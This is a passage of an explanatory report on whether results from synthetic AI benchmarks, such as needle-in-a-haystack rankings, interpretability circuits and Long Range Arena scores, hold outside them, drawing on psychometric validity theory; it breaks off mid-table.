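# Testing whether results from a synthetic AI benchmark, both model rankings and internal mechanisms, hold outside it

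## Synthetic benchmarks, model rankings and internal mechanisms: the basics

A benchmark is a set of test items with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI models. In a synthetic benchmark, a program generates the items from rules or templates that the researchers wrote. A template is a fixed sentence frame with slots for names, places or numbers. Synthetic benchmarks are common in research on language models, the systems behind chatbots, which write by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Researchers use these benchmarks to produce capability rankings, which order models or model designs by score, and mechanistic findings, which are claims about which internal parts of a model produce a behaviour, and how.

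A model ranking or a mechanistic finding can be an artefact of how the benchmark was built, meaning that it would change or vanish if someone built the test differently to measure the same ability. Researchers can check a ranking by comparing it with the ranking from an external benchmark, which other people designed for another purpose and without the same templates. They can check a mechanistic finding with a transfer test, applying what they found on one dataset, unchanged, to another.

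### The needle-in-a-haystack test

In the needle-in-a-haystack test, researchers hide one sentence (the needle) in a long unrelated text (the haystack), then ask the model a question that only the needle answers. *KV Cache Compression, But What Must We Give in Return?* (2024) traces the task to two early versions. Mohtashami and Jaggi hid a pass key in repeated filler such as "The grass is green." Greg Kamradt took Paul Graham's essays about startups and inserted a sentence recommending a sandwich in San Francisco's Dolores Park on a sunny day. The page for Kamradt's code, PyPI's *Needle In A Haystack*, lists three steps: insert the needle, ask for it, and repeat with the needle at other depths and in texts of other lengths. This produces a grid of scores, one for each combination of depth and length.

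Average the grid for each model and the result is a ranking. Machlab (2024), in *LLM In-Context Recall is Prompt Dependent*, did this for nine models and three needles. One needle was Kamradt's. Another kept Kamradt's sentence but swapped in invented places, Thornfield Hollow and its nature preserve. The last stated that an invented company, PistachioAI, received a patent before an early funding round. Most models faced 35 lengths and 35 depths, so 1,225 prompts per needle. GPT-4 Turbo graded every answer from 1 to 5, and a model's score is its share of the possible points. (On that scale a model that never found the needle would still get 20%.)

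| Model | San Francisco | Thornfield Hollow | PistachioAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 99.80% | 99.43% | 99.97% |
| WizardLM 70B | 99.80% | 99.79% | 100.00% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo 0125 | 99.36% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo 1106 | 98.89% | 99.79% | 99.93% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 98.82% | 96.72% | 99.79% |
| Llama 2 13B | 97.42% | 94.09% | 99.87% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 90.50% | 94.78% | 98.32% |
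| GPT-4 Turbo | 68.22% | 93.70% | 100.00% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 44.10% | 40.93% | 43.59% |

GPT-4 Turbo tied for first place on one needle and ranked eighth of nine on another. Machlab found that it often answered with ordinary travel tips from its training, such as a visit to the Golden Gate Bridge, instead of the San Francisco needle. These models are old now, but researchers still use needle tests to rank new designs. *SATFormer* (2026) compares six architectures (blueprints for how a model's parts connect) on a needle test. The SATFormer design ranked fifth on 4,000-token texts and third on 32,000-token texts.

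The same prompts can also show where in a model the retrieving happens, though this takes some knowledge of how the models work. Nearly all of them are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, and a stack of layers then updates that list. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update at position i in layer l as

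h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + f(i, l)

Here h is the running list, which researchers call the residual stream. The term a comes from the layer's attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. Each head assigns weights that sum to 1 to the current and earlier tokens, then outputs a weighted mixture of information from those positions. The term f comes from a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means the model gives that token a higher probability of coming next.

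While a model repeats the needle, one can record which attention heads attend to it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this for four model families in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* and found that roughly one head in twenty did most of the copying. They named these retrieval heads. The same artificial task has thus produced both a model ranking and a finding about internal mechanisms.

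### Why researchers build such tasks, and what the control costs

*The First Drop of Ink* (2026) says the needle test is popular because it is easy to control and build. Control matters because real documents vary in many ways at once. A longer contract is usually also more complicated, so a lower score could be due to either length or complexity. In a needle test, the researcher can lengthen the text with filler and keep everything else the same.

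The researcher also knows the right answer, because they wrote it, and can always generate more items. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) used needles with a random code of five letters and digits. There are more than 60 million such codes even with capital letters only, and the program invents each one on the spot, so no model can have memorised the answer in training. Random codes also make it easy to build a counterfactual pair, two prompts that are identical except for the code. Any difference in the model's internal activity must then come from the code. Two natural documents that allow the same inference would be very hard to find.

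Synthetic benchmarks can also save money. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, puts one training run of a model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) at roughly $100,000. Synthetic tasks can show differences between architectures in models with under 100 million parameters, at a hundredth to a thousandth of the cost per run.

A task this tightly controlled may stop resembling the ability it stands for. Anthropic's Claude 2.1, for example, did badly on Kamradt's test in November 2023. Anthropic's *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1* reports that the model often replied that the essays gave no definite answer. Anthropic's staff added one sentence to the start of the model's reply, saying that the most relevant sentence in the text would follow, and the score rose from 27% to 98%. When they asked about a line that Graham really had written, the model answered correctly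 at every depth without the added sentence. Anthropic had an obvious interest in showing that the model could find information in a long text, but a 71-point gain from one added sentence is hard to explain if it couldn't. The original score seems to have measured mostly the model's tendency not to rely on a sentence that looked out of place.

A needle test can also be too easy. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), a technical report from a company that sells retrieval software, points out that the standard question and needle share wording, so a model can succeed by matching words. Once scores reach the ceiling, they also can't show further improvement. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tracked a model from the Chinese company Tencent as it trained on long documents. Its needle score stayed at 100% from 50 billion training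 tokens onward, but the probability the model gave to the correct answer, a finer measure, kept improving until about 150 billion.

### Comparing two rankings with Spearman's ρ

To compare two rankings, researchers usually calculate Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ (rho). It runs from 1 (both tests put the models in the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (exactly reversed). For n models without ties,

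ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and Σ means adding up over all models. Take five invented models, one needle test and one set of questions about real company reports:

| Model | Needle score | Rank | Report score | Rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98 | 1 | 62 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 95 | 2 | 70 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 90 | 3 | 55 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
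| D | 71 | 4 | 58 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 60 | 5 | 31 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 4)/(5 × 24) = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

With few models, a high ρ is weak evidence that two tests are related. Five models can be ranked in only 120 ways, and 8 of those would give a ρ of 0.8 or higher, so two completely unrelated tests would agree this well about one time in fifteen.

Another weakness of ρ is that a single model can change it substantially, as Machlab's scores show. Some of the scores are tied, so tied models share the average of their ranks, and ρ is then the ordinary correlation between the two columns of ranks. It is 0.87 between the San Francisco and Thornfield Hollow needles, but only 0.58 between San Francisco and PistachioAI. Leaving out GPT-4 Turbo raises the second figure to 0.92. Ranks also ignore the size of the gaps between scores. On the PistachioAI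 needle, fourth and fifth place are 0.04 percentage points apart and the last two models are 55 points apart, but the formula counts both gaps equally.

### Ablation, patching, circuits and probes

A head that attends to the needle might still contribute nothing to the answer. Researchers check this by altering parts of the model and measuring the effect. The crudest method is ablation, which means disabling a component. Bayram disabled 87 heads in OLMo-2, an open model, and accuracy on the needle test fell from 1.00 to 0.00. Disabling 87 randomly chosen heads had no effect.

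When researchers disable a component, they still have to choose what it outputs. Zero is the simplest choice, but later parts of the model may depend on the component's usual output, so a zero can impair the model in ways unrelated to the task. Many researchers therefore use mean ablation, which replaces the component's output with its average over a reference set of texts. This removes the variation between texts but keeps the part of the output that is constant.

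Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the model on both prompts of a counterfactual pair, say one with the code 7KQ2X and one with M4T9B. During the run on the first prompt, the researcher replaces one head's activity with its activity from the second. If the model now answers M4T9B, or becomes more likely to, the head was carrying the code. If nothing changes, either the head does not carry the code or other heads carry it too.

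A circuit is a subset of a model's components, usually several working together, and the connections between them that, according to the researchers, carries out a task. A simple circuit described in the survey by Rai, Zhou and colleagues uses two heads to continue repeated text. If "D" was followed by "urs" earlier in the text, as in "Dursley", one head marks that "urs" as having come after "D". When "D" appears again, the other head finds that mark and raises the score of "urs".

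To test a proposed circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, give a common formula for this faithfulness:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m measures performance, typically as the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a particular wrong one. G is the full model, C is the model with only the circuit intact, and ∅ is the empty model, with every component ablated. Suppose the full model scores 4.0, the empty one 0.5 and the circuit 3.3. Then f = (3.3 − 0.5)/(4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8/3.5 = 0.8, so the circuit accounts for 80% of the behaviour.

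The value of f can be above 1 or below 0. Some components push against the right answer, so a circuit that leaves them out can score higher than the full model. For example, a circuit score of 4.7 gives f = 1.2. A circuit can also score lower than no circuit at all, if its parts favour the wrong answer and the components that would correct them are gone. A circuit score of −0.2 gives f = −0.2. Rai and colleagues got f = −0.17 when they took a circuit they had found on addition problems and tested it on a task about which object is in which box.

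Researchers also use "faithfulness" for other quantities. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), it is a distance between the circuit's predictions and the full model's, so a perfect circuit scores 0, not 1. Faithfulness figures from different papers are directly comparable only if the papers define the term the same way.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property from a model's internal activity, such as whether the haystack contains a needle, without changing that activity. They often report its quality as AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen text with a needle a higher score than a randomly chosen text without one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1. A good probe shows that the information is present in the activity, but the model may not use it.

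### Indirect object identification

Most early work on circuits in language models relied on a few small templated tasks, and the standard one is indirect object identification. The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and should continue with "Mary". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) explains that the task is appealing because its single-token answer is easy to score and its template varies only along dimensions that the researcher controls.

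Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced the task in *Interpretability in the Wild* to study GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. They wrote 15 templates and filled them from lists of 100 first names, 20 common places and 20 common objects. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences, and the average logit difference was 3.56. For counterfactuals, they used the same sentences with three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar but removes the answer.

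Working backwards from the output, they arrived at a circuit of 26 heads that follows a simple recipe: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, output the one that is left. One group of heads detects that "John" has occurred before. Another group uses this signal to turn attention away from John, and a last group, the Name Mover Heads, copies "Mary" to the output. With everything outside the circuit mean-ablated, the logit difference was still 87% of the full model's. (Wang and colleagues simply divided one by the other, without subtracting an empty baseline.)

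When the team ablated all the Name Mover Heads, the logit difference fell by only 5% even on the original templates, because other heads took over the copying. So a component can be active even if ablating it changes nothing. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that the circuit's 87% score depends on the details of the ablation. In the setting closest to the original hypothesis, the median was well over 100%.

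A further problem is that every template contains the wrong name twice and the right name once. A model can therefore answer "Mary" either by working out who is receiving the apple or by picking the name that appears only once. To distinguish these strategies, Wang and colleagues inserted a short sentence that mentions Mary again. This did not change who gives what to whom, but the share of wrong answers rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. With an extra mention of John instead, the share was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the increase. Some of the heads also began attending to the second "Mary", which cannot happen in the original sentences and is not covered by the published account of the circuit.

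That experiment added one sentence and Machlab's changed the needle, so both groups of researchers kept most of their own test. Somebody else starting from scratch would choose different texts, questions and scoring. Would the models still rank in the same order, and would the same heads, circuit or probe still account for their behavior?

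## What agreement with an outside benchmark can prove in principle

Psychologists worked out most of the theory behind these questions in the 1950s, when they needed a way to check their tests for anxiety, intelligence and other attributes that nobody can observe directly.

### Construct, convergent, discriminant and external validity

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, call the attribute behind a test score a construct. In a needle test, the construct might be the ability to find information in a long text. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures its construct. Researchers usually have no perfect measure of the construct to compare the test with, so Cronbach and Meehl propose spelling out what the theory of the construct predicts, including which things should not correlate with the test, and checking those predictions.

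Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test that correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition. Suppose it also correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the student is, and at 0.55 with how badly the student thinks after painful electric shocks. Both results fit anxiety, and if the test has almost no correlation with social class or career aims, ambition becomes an unlikely explanation. They argue that varied predictions like these are stronger evidence than predictions about very similar behaviour, because a single rival explanation is unlikely to fit them all.

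The outside measure can be wrong too. Cronbach and Meehl describe a psychiatrist who rates a patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. That may be no better a sign of rigidity than the test the rating is supposed to check. So if a needle test and a set of questions about real contracts rank models differently, either one could be the flawed measure.

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, divide validation into two parts. Convergent validity means that different methods of measuring the same attribute agree. Discriminant validity means that tests of different attributes agree less than that. Both are necessary because test scores reflect the method as well as the attribute. In one of their examples, a 1937 study of drives in animals, hunger and thirst correlated at 0.87 when the experimenter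 measured both with an activity wheel. That is about as high as the correlation between repeated measurements of the same drive on the wheel (0.83 for hunger, 0.92 for thirst). But hunger measured on the wheel correlated at only 0.48 with hunger measured in an obstruction box. The wheel scores seem to have depended more on the wheel than on which drive the experimenter was measuring.

A high correlation can therefore count against a test. Campbell and Fiske's classic case is a test of social intelligence from the 1930s. Three of its subtests correlated at 0.23 to 0.31 with each other, but at 0.29 to 0.40 with subtests of general mental alertness that used different methods. These figures give little reason to think that the test measured a separate social ability. Discriminant validity is also never complete, since researchers can only show that a test differs from the alternatives they tried.

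Campbell and Stanley (1963), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, define external validity as the question of which populations, settings, treatments and measures an effect generalises to, and warn that nobody can ever answer it completely. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Experiments and Generalized Causal Inference*, distinguish it from construct validity, which concerns what a study's particulars represent. Construct validity covers whether a needle score represents long-text retrieval, and external validity covers whether disabling the same heads would also damage answers about contracts. They add that generalising need not mean going from narrow to broad, and give the example of asking whether a preschool programme that raised reading scores in Memphis would raise maths scores in Dallas. Similarly, showing that a finding carries over from needles to contracts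 does not show that it holds for retrieval in general.

### How AI benchmark papers handle validity

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, checked how often benchmark authors do any of this. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and filtered them to the 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for language models. Twenty-nine experts then coded the papers.

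| Practice | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Defines what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gives evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Uses constructed tasks, at least in part | 40.7% |
| Compares with other benchmarks of similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Compares with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

The 53.4% is generous because it includes authors who only suggested that their design better captured what users want. The figures are also approximate, because the two reviewers who separately coded a sample of 46 papers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Still, about two-thirds of the papers made no comparison with a similar benchmark. Psychologists may not follow their field's advice much better. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that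 few of them test construct validity the way Cronbach and Meehl recommended.

Cronbach and Meehl also insist that researchers validate an inference from a test, never the test itself. The same scores can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. For example, Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a popular set of maths word problems, generally valid as a measure of grade-school maths. They are more cautious about treating it as a measure of logical reasoning, since the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic.

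### Are rankings safer than scores?

In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) divide the inference from a benchmark score to a general claim into steps. Researchers infer from the benchmark's items to unseen items of the same kind, then to other benchmarks, then to the underlying task, and each step needs its own assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that the step to other benchmarks is much easier to defend for rankings than for scores. Their main evidence is ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, where models scored lower on rebuilt versions but their ranking stayed the same.

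A little algebra shows why this can happen. Say model i scores s(i) on the first benchmark and loses δ(i) points on the second. A claim about scores needs every δ to be close to zero. A claim that model i beats model j needs only

δ(i) − δ(j) < s(i) − s(j)

so the second benchmark can be much harder, as long as it is about equally harder for both. If two models score 90 and 80 and then lose 40 and 35 points, they end up at 50 and 45, in the same order. But if the weaker model loses only 25 points, it finishes ahead, 55 to 50.

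Synthetic benchmarks may well break this condition more often than ImageNet did, since a quirk of a template can lower one model's score and barely affect another's. In Machlab's results, switching from the PistachioAI needle to the San Francisco one lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score by 32 points and Llama 2 70B's by less than a fifth of a point.

Even when the order is stable, it can mislead. One reason is that a fixed set of items will keep giving the same order even if the order is partly luck. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss the Fragile Families Challenge, a 2017 contest to predict how the lives of American 15-year-olds had turned out, which attracted 160 models. When researchers repeatedly redrew the test set at random from the existing data, the winning model for school grades changed in more than half of the draws. Somebody who ran only the original test again would never have noticed. (Here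 synthetic benchmarks have an advantage, since their authors can generate fresh items and see whether the order survives.)

The contest also shows that a model can rank first and still be poor. The best model for predicting school grades scored 0.19 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average. It is easier to argue that rankings hold, but anyone deciding whether a model is reliable enough to review contracts needs its score on contracts.

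The gaps between models' scores can shrink without changing the models' ranking. When experts relabelled ImageNet photographs to allow several correct labels per picture, the differences between models got smaller, though rankings were mostly consistent across scoring methods. A new architecture that ranks first on a synthetic benchmark could likewise stay first on an outside one but lose nearly all of its advantage.

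The correlation between two benchmarks also depends on the range of models tested. Campbell and Fiske point out that correlations fall when the people in a sample are too similar. Conversely, a set of models that runs from very weak to very strong can produce a high ρ even if the two benchmarks disagree about the order of every closely matched pair. Researchers choosing between two similar designs care mostly about those pairs.

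The most serious problem is that two benchmarks can share the same flaw. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of benchmarks require structured output, such as JSON, which some models find difficult to produce. If two reasoning tests both require it, models that are bad at formatting will rank low on both. The ranking will be stable across the tests, but it will partly reflect formatting skill. Using ranks instead of scores does not solve this, because Freiesleben and Zezulka's argument only makes it easier to generalize from one benchmark to another. Inferring the ability itself from benchmark results still depends on what the benchmarks have in common.

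### New inputs, a new task or a new model

A mechanistic finding has the form "in this model, these components do this job on these inputs". It can therefore fail to generalise in several ways, which researchers do not always separate. Take the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small:

- New inputs: does it still explain the model's answers when someone rewrites the sentences without the original templates?
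- A new task: do the same heads help GPT-2 small keep track of who owns what in a story?
- A new model: does a larger GPT-2, or a model from another company, have a circuit like it?

A positive answer to one of these questions does not imply a positive answer to the others. For example, if every model learned the same trick for the same template, the circuit would generalise across models but not across wordings.

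Mechanistic Validity's *External Validity* (2026), a proposed checklist for this kind of research, warns that the indirect object circuit may be a shortcut specific to its template. To pass the relevant check, an effect must shrink by no more than 30% across at least two variants of the prompt and must also appear in another model of the same family. Because the check combines new inputs and new models, a result reported only as "fail" would not show which one was the problem. The 30% limit is a convention, but choosing a limit in advance is better than having none.

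The checklist also has a counterpart to discriminant validity. Disabling the component should reduce performance on the task at least three times as much as on some related task. Without this comparison, a head that the model needs for almost every task would appear to be specific to names.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, concentrates on new models. The difficulty is that it isn't obvious what "the same circuit" means in two models. Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, imagines a researcher who finds that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of a small model link adjectives to their nouns. If someone trains that model again from different random starting values, there is no reason to expect heads 1 and 2 to do this job, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Trott proposes five ways in which the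 two mechanisms could still correspond:

| Axis | The mechanisms match if they |
|---|---|
| Functional | do the same job, so that disabling them has similar effects |
| Developmental | appear at a similar point in training |
| Positional | sit at a similar depth in the model |
| Relational | connect to other components in similar ways |
| Configurational | occupy similar regions of the space of weights or activity |

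Trott regards the functional match as the minimum, and the others as extra evidence that two mechanisms are alike.

As a trial, Trott looked for heads that attend to the immediately preceding token. The models were four sizes of Pythia, an open family, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine training runs of each size. A head's score was its average attention from each token to the one before:

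R = (1/(n − 1)) Σ A(i, i−1), summed from i = 2 to n

where n is the number of tokens in a sentence and A(i, i−1) is the weight that the head assigns from token i to token i−1. In all four sizes, heads with high scores emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. Their position was less predictable. In the smallest model they ended up in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others.

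The agreement on timing is striking, but the models are closely related and all trained on the same data. The paper acknowledges that Trott measured only where the heads attend, not how removing them affects the model's predictions. So the trial did not test the functional axis, the one Trott considers essential. The result about position is weaker still, because it changed when Trott used a different measure of attention.

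An attention head's number in one model doesn't identify a matching head in another, so researchers can't apply a circuit from one model to another unchanged. They have to search again, and among hundreds of heads they will probably find something that looks similar. Mechanistic Validity therefore recommends fixing the criterion for a match before the search and reporting how close the match is, instead of a plain yes or no. A strict transfer test, which applies the same circuit unchanged, is possible only within one model, on new inputs or a new task.

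### What a pass and a failure mean

Say a researcher has found a circuit on one templated dataset and can't decide whether it is a general mechanism or an artefact of the template. They consider the two equally likely and run a transfer test. How much they should learn depends on how likely each explanation made the result. The following probabilities are invented:

| Second dataset | Chance of a pass if general | Chance of a pass if artefact | Probability of "general" after a pass | Probability of "general" after a failure |
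|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the templates | 95% | 85% | 53% | 25% |
| Shares no templates | 60% | 10% | 86% | 31% |

A pass raises the researcher's confidence from 50% to 86% if the datasets share no templates, but barely raises it if they do, because an artefact of the template would also have passed. Even without shared templates, confidence stays below 100% because the datasets may have something else in common, such as a wrong answer that always appears twice.

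Failure, by contrast, is stronger evidence against a circuit when the new data is close to the original. If a circuit fails on new sentences from its own templates, with only the names changed, there is hardly any explanation other than a flaw in the circuit, whereas a failure on a very different dataset has several other possible explanations.

A circuit can get a low faithfulness score on a new task because the full model can't do the task, which leaves no behaviour for the circuit to explain. The score is then meaningless, because the formula divides by the gap between the full model's performance and the empty model's, which is small. If the full model scores 0.6, the empty one 0.5 and the circuit 0.2, then f = (0.2 − 0.5)/(0.6 − 0.5) = −3. The full model could barely do the task, so this score isn't evidence that the circuit failed. Researchers should check the full model's performance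 first, and draw no conclusion about the circuit if it is poor.

The model may also be able to do the new task without needing the mechanism. Rai and colleagues' addition circuit scored −0.17 on the task about objects in boxes. That score isn't evidence against the circuit as an account of addition, since few people would expect an addition circuit to be used for that task. If anything, it slightly supports the account, because it suggests that the circuit isn't just a set of components that every task requires.

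Finally, the mechanism may really be narrow. The new task requires the same ability, but the model uses other components to succeed at it.

Ablation can help to tell these apart. If disabling the circuit's components in the full model ruins performance on the new task, the model uses them there, and the circuit was only missing some parts. If performance doesn't change, the model may not need them, though other heads may have taken over, as they did when Wang and colleagues disabled the Name Mover Heads. But ablation can't distinguish a narrow mechanism from a task that never needed it, because performance is unchanged in both cases. That distinction depends on whether the original claim covered the new task, and the researcher has to state this before running the test.

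Cronbach and Meehl list similar options for a psychologist whose prediction fails: the test doesn't measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction is wrong, or the experiment didn't test the prediction properly. They allow the psychologist to revise the theory, but only if the revision is tested on new data. So a researcher who responds to a failed transfer by limiting the claim to sentences with exactly two names needs to test the narrower claim on new sentences of that kind.

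Disagreement between rankings is just as ambiguous. Campbell and Fiske suggest that both tests may be bad, one may measure something else, or the attribute may not be a single thing. The last seems quite likely for an attribute like "long-context ability", which could easily be several abilities that different benchmarks sample in different proportions.

### What "independently designed" has to mean

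A pass on the second test counts only if that test is independent of the first. Campbell and Fiske's standard is that there should be no prior reason to think the two methods share a source of variation. Where that is impossible, they want the materials, situation, observers and scoring to vary as much as possible. They also treat independence as a matter of degree. Agreement between nearly identical methods shows reliability, meaning that a measurement repeats, and agreement between very different methods shows validity. Agreement between two needle tests with different needles mostly shows reliability.

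Benchmarks by different authors are not necessarily independent, because they can share items or the style of a language model that generated items for both. Bean and colleagues found that 42.6% of benchmark papers reused data from existing benchmarks and 31.2% generated data with language models.

The rival explanation determines which features the second test must not share with the first. If models may be finding the needle by matching words in the question, a new template with the same overlap in wording can't rule that out, however different it looks. For circuits, the counterfactual pairs and the measure matter as well as the sentences. Two datasets with different sentences still share much of their method if both swap one name for another and score the logit difference between two names.

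The second test must also have played no part in producing the result. Freiesleben and Zezulka's first condition for trusting any benchmark score is that the evaluation data must be independent of the model. Likewise, researchers must not use the second test's results to choose a circuit or to decide which transfer test to report. If an artefact has a 10% chance of passing any one unrelated test, a researcher who tries five such tests has a 41% chance of at least one pass.

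The second test must still measure the same ability, however, which limits how different it can be. The more it differs from the original, the stronger the evidence from a pass, but the easier it is to explain away a failure. Running several tests that differ more and more from the original is therefore more informative, because it can show where the finding stops holding. For example, the first test could use new names, the next new sentence frames, and the last documents not written for research.

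## Experiments that change how a benchmark is built

The most direct way for researchers to look for an artefact is to change one choice in how they build or run the test, while still measuring the same ability, and see whether the models rank in the same order. Because only that choice has changed, they know what caused any difference, which they wouldn't know after comparing two unrelated benchmarks.

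### The Long Range Arena

In 2020, Tay and colleagues published the Long Range Arena, a set of six tasks for comparing architectures on long inputs. Three are synthetic. ListOps consists of nested lists of operations, such as taking the maximum of several digits and the result of an inner list. In Pathfinder and PathX, the model has to trace a line in a generated drawing, which it receives as a single row of pixels (1,024 in Pathfinder and 16,384 in PathX). The other three tasks use real film reviews, research papers and small photographs, which the model reads one character or pixel at a time.

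Researchers normally trained each model from scratch, meaning that it started with random parameters and learned only from the task's labelled examples. Transformers trained this way averaged about 54% and did no better than chance on PathX. S4, a state space model, averaged 86%. A state space model reads a sequence step by step and keeps a running summary of it:

x(n) = A·x(n−1) + B·u(n),  y(n) = C·x(n)

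Here u(n) is the input at step n, x(n) is the summary and y(n) is the output. S4 starts with values chosen so that the influence of old inputs fades slowly. The 32-point gap seemed to show that this design was far better at long inputs, and many later papers cited the Transformer's poor scores as a reason to develop new architectures.

Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023), in *Never Train from Scratch*, suspected the training protocol. Before training each model on the labels, they pretrained it on the same inputs without labels. They hid half of the pixels in an image, 15% of the characters in a text or 10% of the symbols in a ListOps problem, and trained the model to fill them in. In another version, they trained it to predict the next element of the sequence. They call this self-pretraining because it uses no data from outside the task.

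| Model | Training | ListOps | Text | Retrieval | Image | Pathfinder | PathX | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Transformer | From scratch | 36.4 | 64.3 | 57.5 | 42.4 | 71.4 | Chance | 53.7 |
| Original Transformer | Self-pretrained | 59.2 | 88.8 | 90.4 | 76.0 | 88.5 | 88.1 | 81.8 |
| Better-tuned Transformer | From scratch | 47.9 | 79.1 | 82.3 | 75.0 | 76.6 | 84.7 | 74.3 |
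| Better-tuned Transformer | Self-pretrained | 61.5 | 91.0 | 91.6 | 86.0 | 94.2 | 93.0 | 86.2 |
| S4 | From scratch | 59.6 | 86.8 | 90.9 | 88.7 | 94.2 | 96.4 | 86.1 |
| S4 | Self-pretrained | 61.3 | 90.3 | 88.7 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 96.9 | 86.8 |

The first two rows are the cleanest comparison because Amos and colleagues kept the model sizes that Tay and colleagues had used. The average rose by 28 points. The better-tuned Transformer was larger on some tasks and used a more modern position encoding. It reached 74.3% even when trained from scratch, so part of the original deficit came from a weak configuration.

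The paper's main comparison is between a pretrained Transformer (86.2%) and an S4 without pretraining (86.1%). When both are pretrained, S4 is still ahead on average, but by about half a point instead of 12, and each model wins three of the six tasks. S4 could also handle a version of PathX with 65,536 pixels, which required too much compute to run with the Transformer.

Pretraining takes extra computation, so Amos and colleagues fixed the total number of passes through the data and varied how many went to pretraining. When a fifth of the passes went to pretraining, the Transformer's score rose from 79.1% to 90.2% on Text and from 75.0% to 84.5% on Image. S4 rose from 87.5% to 89.5% on Text and lost less than a point on Image. The Transformer therefore overtook S4 on Text with the same total number of passes. They ran this check on only two tasks, but the Transformer's failure on PathX doesn't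 seem to come from a shortage of computation either. After two days of training from scratch on four processors, it got at most 52% of the training examples right. A day of pretraining followed by a day of ordinary training brought it to at least 78%.

Since the data and the architecture stayed the same, most of the original gap must have come from the protocol. A Transformer whose architecture couldn't connect distant parts of a sequence would not have learned to do so from the same sequences without labels. Plausibly, one yes-or-no label for 16,384 pixels gives a model very little to learn from, whereas filling in missing parts of the sequence gives it thousands of small corrections. S4 needs this extra training less because its initial parameters already favour long memory.

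The old protocol also exaggerated the value of S4's more complicated features. On four of the tasks, a much simpler state space model called DLR averaged 77.3% when trained from scratch, against 82.9% for S4. After self-pretraining, DLR averaged 83.4% and S4 84.5%.

Researchers still use the Long Range Arena to compare designs. *WaveSSM* (2026) reports that its new models beat S4 on four of the six tasks. *Block-Biased Mamba for Long-Range Sequence Processing* (2025) lists average scores for many state space models, including 84.9% for S4D and 88.3% for a variant of it. DLR gained 6 points from self-pretraining alone, so I would not conclude much from a 3-point gap between models trained without it.

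### Harder needles and saturated scores

In *Is It Really Long Context if All You Need Is Retrieval?*, Goldman, Jacovi and colleagues (2024) give two useful terms for describing changes to needle tests. Scope is the amount of information a task requires, and dispersion is the difficulty of finding it. The standard needle test is low on both. Researchers can add distractors or make the needle less obvious to raise the dispersion without lengthening the text.

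RULER, a 2024 benchmark by Hsieh and colleagues, includes a version with distractors, in which the text contains several needles of the same form, each with its own key, and the question is about only one of them. NoLiMa, a 2025 benchmark, instead removes the wording shared by the needle and the question. For example, a needle might mention that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, while the question asks who has been to Dresden. Answering requires knowing that the opera house is in Dresden and making a small inference, so a drop in score can't be attributed to retrieval alone.

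Li, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *CoPE*, give a small example of how distractors affect a ranking. They trained three versions of Llama-3-8B on texts of up to 64,000 tokens, changing only how the model encoded token positions. One version used the usual method (RoPE), one removed some of RoPE's components abruptly (HardClip), and one used the team's own method, which fades those components out (CoPE). They compared the versions on RULER and on HELMET, a benchmark that combines a recall test with more realistic tasks such as summarisation.

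| Test | RoPE | HardClip | CoPE |
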